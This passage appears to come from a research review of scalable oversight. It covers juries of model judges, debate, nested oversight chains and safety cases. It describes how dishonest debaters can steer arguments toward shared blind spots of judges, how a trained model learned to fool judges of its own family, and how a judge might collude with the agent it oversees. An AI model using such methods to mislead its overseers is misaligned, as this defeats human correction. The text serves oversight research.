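Giving more weight to accurate judges, or estimating each judge's error pattern from the votes, made little difference, closing at most 11% of the gap. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

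Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0–5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the models. This comparison favours people because their majority label defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them make isn't counted as a mistake.

A larger test found even less benefit from voting. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small models the right answers and had them decide whether solutions were correct. They then formed every panel of three from the five best judges. The most accurate panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. That is about 39 more correct verdicts out of 64,824, a difference well within the margin of error.

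But these panels were a weak test of diversity, since all five judges belonged to Microsoft's Phi-4 family or Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Choosing the most accurate judges may have reduced diversity further, because strong models tend to fail on the same difficult cases. A less accurate judge whose mistakes differed from the others' might have added more, but finding one requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong.

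### Juries and dishonest debaters

A dishonest debater tries to obtain a wrong verdict, which nobody in these tests was doing. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries of several people as a partial remedy.

According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a protocol can correct for a person's random errors by asking them enough times. Asking again doesn't correct a systematic error, but another judge on the panel might not share it.

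Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and each judge would rule wrongly on 50 of them. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority of three will be wrong on about 7 steps, and a majority of nine will usually be right on all of them. But if all the judges share 20 of their 50 errors, a panel of any size will be wrong on at least those 20 steps, and a dishonest debater may need to steer the debate to only one of them.

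Voudouris warns that a jury can even amplify a shared bias. The usual argument for juries is Condorcet's theorem of 1785, which shows that a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, provided each is right more than half of the time. If each is right less than half of the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. On a question that each judge gets right 40% of the time, a majority of nine independent judges is right only 27% of the time. In training, the jury would therefore reward the dishonest debater on such a question more consistently than a single judge would.

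The remedy therefore depends on whether real jurors have different biases and how they combine their views. According to Carro and colleagues, a related paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), leaves open how diversity, discussion and confidence affect juries, and whether people and models should serve on them together. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, also lists pooling and discussion among human raters as open problems.

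### Discussion and voting after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel on their debates about ten technologies. Panels of three or seven models read a debate, gave individual verdicts, and then either voted or discussed the question for three rounds. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others drew on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a panel of seven had to include some models more than once. Every judge again had a planted belief, and in each panel the number of judges with a correct belief differed by one from the number with an incorrect belief.

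In the mixed panels of seven, discussion raised the judges' average accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, but the change was not statistically significant. Mixed panels of three finished at 63.1%, almost the same as mixed panels of seven.

Besides coming from different model families, the judges on the mixed panels had invented personas with different demographic backgrounds, which the copies of Claude lacked. Even before reading the debate, these judges were right 61.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the copies. If judges simply tend to join the majority, discussion will help a panel that is already mostly right.

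Conformity was common, but it doesn't fully explain the results. In the panels of seven copies, outvoted judges with the right belief gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while outvoted judges with the wrong belief adopted it 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Correct answers were more persuasive in the mixed panels, possibly because of the personas or because some models could recall the facts and were less likely to follow their planted beliefs.

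The planted beliefs also limit what the panels of copies can show about the effect of panel size. In panels of three, copies with the right belief were correct 97.1% of the time after the debate, and copies with the wrong belief only 3.9%. The result of a vote among them depends mostly on which belief the researchers gave to the majority, so adding more copies could hardly change it. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, so it is unclear whether their judges needed to discuss the debate at all.

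Forcing a panel of three copies of one model to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion also hurt in Laddha and colleagues' tests, where the best group of different models scored 84.5% after its members criticised one another's verdicts, 3.3 points below its strongest member working alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge that was right.

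For people, voting gave the best results. The majority view in a group was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028). The researchers formed these groups after collecting individual verdicts, about 61% of which were correct after the debate. Voting therefore added only about 1 to 4 points, and most of the improvement came from reading the debate.

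Real discussion among people barely changed their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Among people who instead talked to two models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant gain. The experiment did not test a jury in which people and models both vote, because the models were assigned to argue opposite sides.

### What mixing families can remove

A mixed panel is a good way to reduce a preference that only one family has. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave their own family about 7 percentage points more than other judges did. If a panel averages the scores of four families equally, one related judge adds less than 2 points. When every competing family has one judge on the panel, the preferences should largely cancel out. A developer supervising a single family can also leave related judges off the panel.

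Mixing model families can also block some learned exploits, but how well it does so depends on the voting rule. After Zhou trained a Qwen model on its own verdicts, the Qwen judge accepted 91% of the model's wrong answers, a Gemma judge 92% and a Llama judge 57%. A majority vote of these three would have approved at least 83% of the wrong answers, because the Qwen and Gemma judges must both have accepted that many. Requiring all three to approve would have reduced this to 57% or less, but would probably have rejected more correct answers. The model was not trained against the Llama judge, however, and one trained against the whole panel might learn tricks that work on every member.

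No voting rule can correct a mistake that all the judges make, and a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily avoid it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language model judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. Language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Decider, they repeated 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. Decider is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it is also a language model despite its unusual output format.

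Rao and Callison-Burch also tried letting a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and pass the rest to a language model. Even when they used the human labels to choose the best confidence cut-off, this gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

Some of these shared errors may be differences in standards. On six of the seven tasks that used rating scales, Jev and all the language model judges gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If the aim is to reproduce human judgement, a shared difference in standards is still a problem, and adding more models with the same standards would only make the panel look more certain. A panel can reveal errors only through disagreement among its members, so finding a mistake they all make requires an outside check, such as known answers or human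 verdicts.

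## Chains of overseers and a change of architecture

Judges can form a chain instead of a panel that assesses a single system. A trusted model judges a somewhat stronger successor, which then judges the next model. People would only need to check the first model themselves. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes a version of this called bootstrapping, in which already aligned AI systems help design and align later ones.

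### Rating judges and debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how likely such a chain of overseers is to succeed. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. In their debate game, two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge won if it picked the correct answer. They used 20 questions from each of four datasets and 13 models from five developers.

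Each model received one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. The ratings use Kenton and colleagues' 2024 formula for rating debaters, with 400 in place of 500. A judge therefore has a 50% chance of winning if the ratings are equal and a 9% chance if the debater's rating is 400 points higher.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once extra ability no longer helps.

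On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters. This gives some encouragement that a judge can improve without its opponents improving too, although the debaters' scores would also stay flat if both sides argued better, because their gains would largely cancel out. Two other datasets gave similar results. On the fourth, a set of yes/no questions, general ability made little difference in either role.

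### From one debate to a chain

Engels and colleagues call this kind of chain nested scalable oversight. They divide the gap in general ability between the first judge and the final system into $n$ equal steps, with a new judge at each step. The chain succeeds only if every judge wins, so they calculate its chance of success by multiplying the judges' chances of winning.

Adding links makes each gap smaller but gives the chain more chances to fail. Suppose that game ratings rise point for point with general ability, that a judge is rated 400 points above a debater of the same general ability, and that the final system is 800 points more capable than the first judge. The Elo formula then gives

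$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(800/n-400)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

The chance of success is 9% with one link, 25% with two, 33% with four and 27% with eight. Without the judge's 400-point advantage, one link would be best, but it would succeed only 1% of the time. A chain therefore helps only if the judge already has an advantage in the game.

For the debate game, Engels and colleagues estimated the success of the best chain from the lines they had fitted to their data. Success falls as the total gap grows. It is 51.7% at a gap of 400 points and levels off near 50%, which is what a judge guessing at random would score in a single debate. (Two random judges in a row would both be right only 25% of the time, so 51.7% is close to chance only if the best chain has one link.)

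These estimates go well beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. The researchers assumed that the fitted lines continue for more capable models without leveling off. The flat results on yes/no questions show that the lines depend on the kind of question, and later links in the chain would probably face new kinds of questions.

In weak-to-strong training, a related method, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and often becomes more accurate than the weaker model. But Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the strong model often did worse than its weak supervisors when the data distribution changed.

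Each step in the chain also assumes that the debater will make an honest and competent judge. The games did not test this, and a judge picking the right answer does not show it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, discuss a similar chain in which each generation of AI agents gathers evidence about the safety of the next. They point out that each assessment has to cover both whether the new agent is secretly pursuing its own aims and whether anyone will be able to check its work well enough to assess the agent after it.

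*Trust Functions* (2026) tested a chain of weak-to-strong training. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters taught a larger Qwen3 model to play strategy games, that model taught a larger one, and so on up to 14 billion parameters. The final model scored 39.1, compared with 38.1 when it learned directly from the smallest model. When the researchers filtered out labels that seemed untrustworthy, the final model scored 48.2 with the chain and 44.1 without it. Intermediate teachers can therefore help, at least within one model family and when no student is trying to mislead its teacher.

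### Links that fail together

Engels and colleagues multiply the links' chances of success, which assumes that the links are independent, though they acknowledge that real links may not be. If five links each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time when the links are independent, and 90% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. If half of each link's risk of failure comes from a cause that affects all five, the chain succeeds 72% of the time.

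Models of the same lineage might well succeed or fail together as overseers. If one model can follow its successor's arguments, that successor can probably follow the arguments of the next model in the lineage. Shared lineage could therefore make oversight more likely to work at every step of a chain. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have measured how strongly success at one step depends on success at the others.

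The effect is the opposite for a panel, because a panel needs only some of its members to be right, while a chain needs every link to hold. Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*: ten safety techniques that back one another up protect no better than one if they share every weakness.

A chain of related models gives less warning of a fault than a chain of unrelated ones. Suppose the first successor has a fault that every later model inherits. If five judges each have an independent 90% chance of noticing it, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But if the whole lineage shares a blind spot that hides the fault, all five will miss it, and their five approvals will give the developer no more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same error in research, where ten papers can all suggest that a new model is safe because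 they all rest on one false assumption.

### How a fault passes from judge to student

A judge can also pass a fault on to a student model through training, even if the student never reads anything the judge writes. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen student models write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge, which returned only scores, was a copy of the student's starting model that the researchers had given a favourite animal, such as the elephant. The rules kept the animals' names out of the lists.

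After 80 training steps, the researchers compared students whose judges favoured different animals. In 18 of the 46 valid versions of the experiment, the students' preferences had moved towards their own judge's favourite. The shifts were small; Kim and Choi give an example in which the odds of one animal's name against the other's change by about 7%. Judges from the other model family also changed the students, but the researchers detected no transfer of the judges' preferences.

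If this holds for larger models, using a judge from an unrelated model family at one link could stop some hidden traits from passing down a chain, though it would not stop mistakes that both families make.

The errors a student inherits depend on the student as well as the judge. Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that certain simple students that learn linearly inherit the errors they can represent and filter out the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. Language models are far more complicated, but the result suggests that a successor with a new architecture could lose some of its judge's errors or pick up more of them, and that one could not predict which from the judge's accuracy.

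### Where the judge enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research in a data centre with no outside connection. The main claims of the case are that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that the error rate stays low while the agent is in use, and that the few remaining errors cannot cause a disaster.

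The second claim involves the judge. Debate is supposed to reach the same answer as an impossibly large process in which models simulating human judges consider every argument and counterargument. A developer therefore has to show that people make few systematic errors on the questions that reach them, and that the model makes few in simulating people. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training.

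The two limits add together. For example, if people are wrong on at most 5% of questions and the model disagrees with their verdicts on at most 3%, the model is wrong on at most 8%.

Extending the sketch's reasoning to a chain of judges shows how this claim could weaken. Suppose the developer compares each new judge only with the previous one and accepts a difference of up to 3% each time. The fifth model judge could then differ from people on 15% of questions and be wrong on 20%. Comparing every new judge directly with people would keep the error limit at 8%, as long as people can still judge the questions.

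Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judgement in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers know the answers. Their main worry about the model judge is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps by colluding with the agent in training. They also warn that separate runs of the agent might coordinate without communicating, because they are all the same system. A judge from the agent's own lineage could plausibly pose a similar risk, although they do not discuss this. They say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

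A new architecture would also affect the first claim, because evidence that an agent has learned to play well depends on how it learns. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after developers have built it. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to manage risks throughout a system's life. By that standard, a developer would have to revisit the claim about the judge whenever the judge or the debaters changed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly calls for repeated tests of whether people can still review and stop AI systems as one generation replaces another.

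### A new design trained on the same text

The smallest change of architecture is a new design that learns from the same text, as current diffusion language models do. Most language models write one word after another, while a diffusion model fills in hidden words throughout a passage. A diffusion model can even be built from an older model. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) copied the weights of an ordinary transformer and changed which words each position could draw on.

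Most assumptions about the judge would probably still hold after this change. The judge could still read the arguments, and people could still check its verdicts. The judge and debaters would probably also make many of the same mistakes, as the small comparison with Mamba suggests.

The judge's measured error rate might not hold when the model it judges has a new architecture. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) compared two diffusion models with similar ordinary models on text containing typos and missing words. In both kinds of model, a simple test of internal activity could distinguish damaged text from clean text more than 93% of the time, yet the two kinds behaved differently. A model with a new architecture could likewise produce misleading arguments that the judge has not seen before, even if it represents language in much the same way as earlier models.

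### A system that learned differently but argues in language

A larger change would be to use a system that can argue in ordinary language but did not learn mainly by predicting human text. Dung and Mai describe a proposal called Scientist AI, which would train neural networks from scratch to form theories about the world and answer questions with explicit probabilities. The resulting system would not pursue goals of its own.

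A judge could still read such a system's statements and check a calculation or a quotation. But the system might not use words as the judge does, and a judge that resists today's misleading arguments might not resist new ones. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents may make mistakes unlike those humans make, and that reviewers may find these hard to spot. A judge trained on human text could also struggle to spot them.

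The change might also help, because a critic that learned differently would probably share fewer blind spots with the judge.

### Arguments that need translation

The largest change would be a system that does not reason in language at all, so that a translator would have to put its arguments into words for the judge. The judge could still assess a clear statement, but it would be judging the translation. In the earlier example, if the translation could mislead the judge on another 4% of questions, the upper limit on errors would rise from 8% to 12%.

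This could get worse if the translator also learns from the judge's verdicts, because that training would reward it for making arguments convincing instead of accurate. A developer would need a way to check the translation that does not depend on the judge's approval.

Buhl and colleagues note that an AI system might know some truths only through patterns it has learned from many examples, with no step-by-step argument that a judge could check. Dung and Mai suggest that AI systems may also become so capable that people could not follow their debates in any format, just as gorillas could not judge a debate between people.

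### How much evidence would carry over

There is a strong case that using model judges ties the evidence to one paradigm. In nearly all recent experiments, both the judge and the debaters learned mainly from human text. The findings on how well a judge follows an argument, which tricks fool it and whether a word limit prevents those tricks are therefore limited to such pairs, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge of their own experiment. Studies with human judges test a different kind of judge, but their debaters were still people or language models.

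A change of paradigm could also bring a sudden jump in ability. A chain depends on small steps in ability, and Dung and Mai warn that after a large jump, the current model may be too weak to give its successor useful feedback. Google DeepMind assumes in its plan that the current paradigm will continue, and says that many of the plan's measures would no longer be appropriate if another paradigm replaced it.

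The opposing argument is that the rules of debate do not specify an architecture, so a developer could keep the rules, replace the judge, and test the new judge under those rules on questions with known answers. In Google DeepMind's plan, the need for good oversight rests only on the assumption that future systems will use learning and search, and a new architecture might well use both.

Successor models may also be related to current ones. The plan argues that the current paradigm has a large lead in expertise and investment, that its continued progress gives developers less reason to look elsewhere, and that no rival approach was close to maturity in 2025. If that remains true, experiments with related models test the situation developers will face.

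Both arguments can be right, because one concerns the evidence and the other the protocol. Replacing and retesting the judge seems a good answer when a new design is trained on the same text. It is a weaker answer when the new system is much more capable, because a judge's success on questions with known answers may be weak evidence of how it will do on the harder questions that developers need oversight for. It is weakest when the arguments are translated, because the developer would have to test the translator too.

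Researchers could already run a modest version of this test. They could have the same judges assess debates between ordinary language models and debates between diffusion models of similar ability, then compare how often each kind of debater misleads the judges. Adding human judges would show whether any difference is specific to language-model judges.
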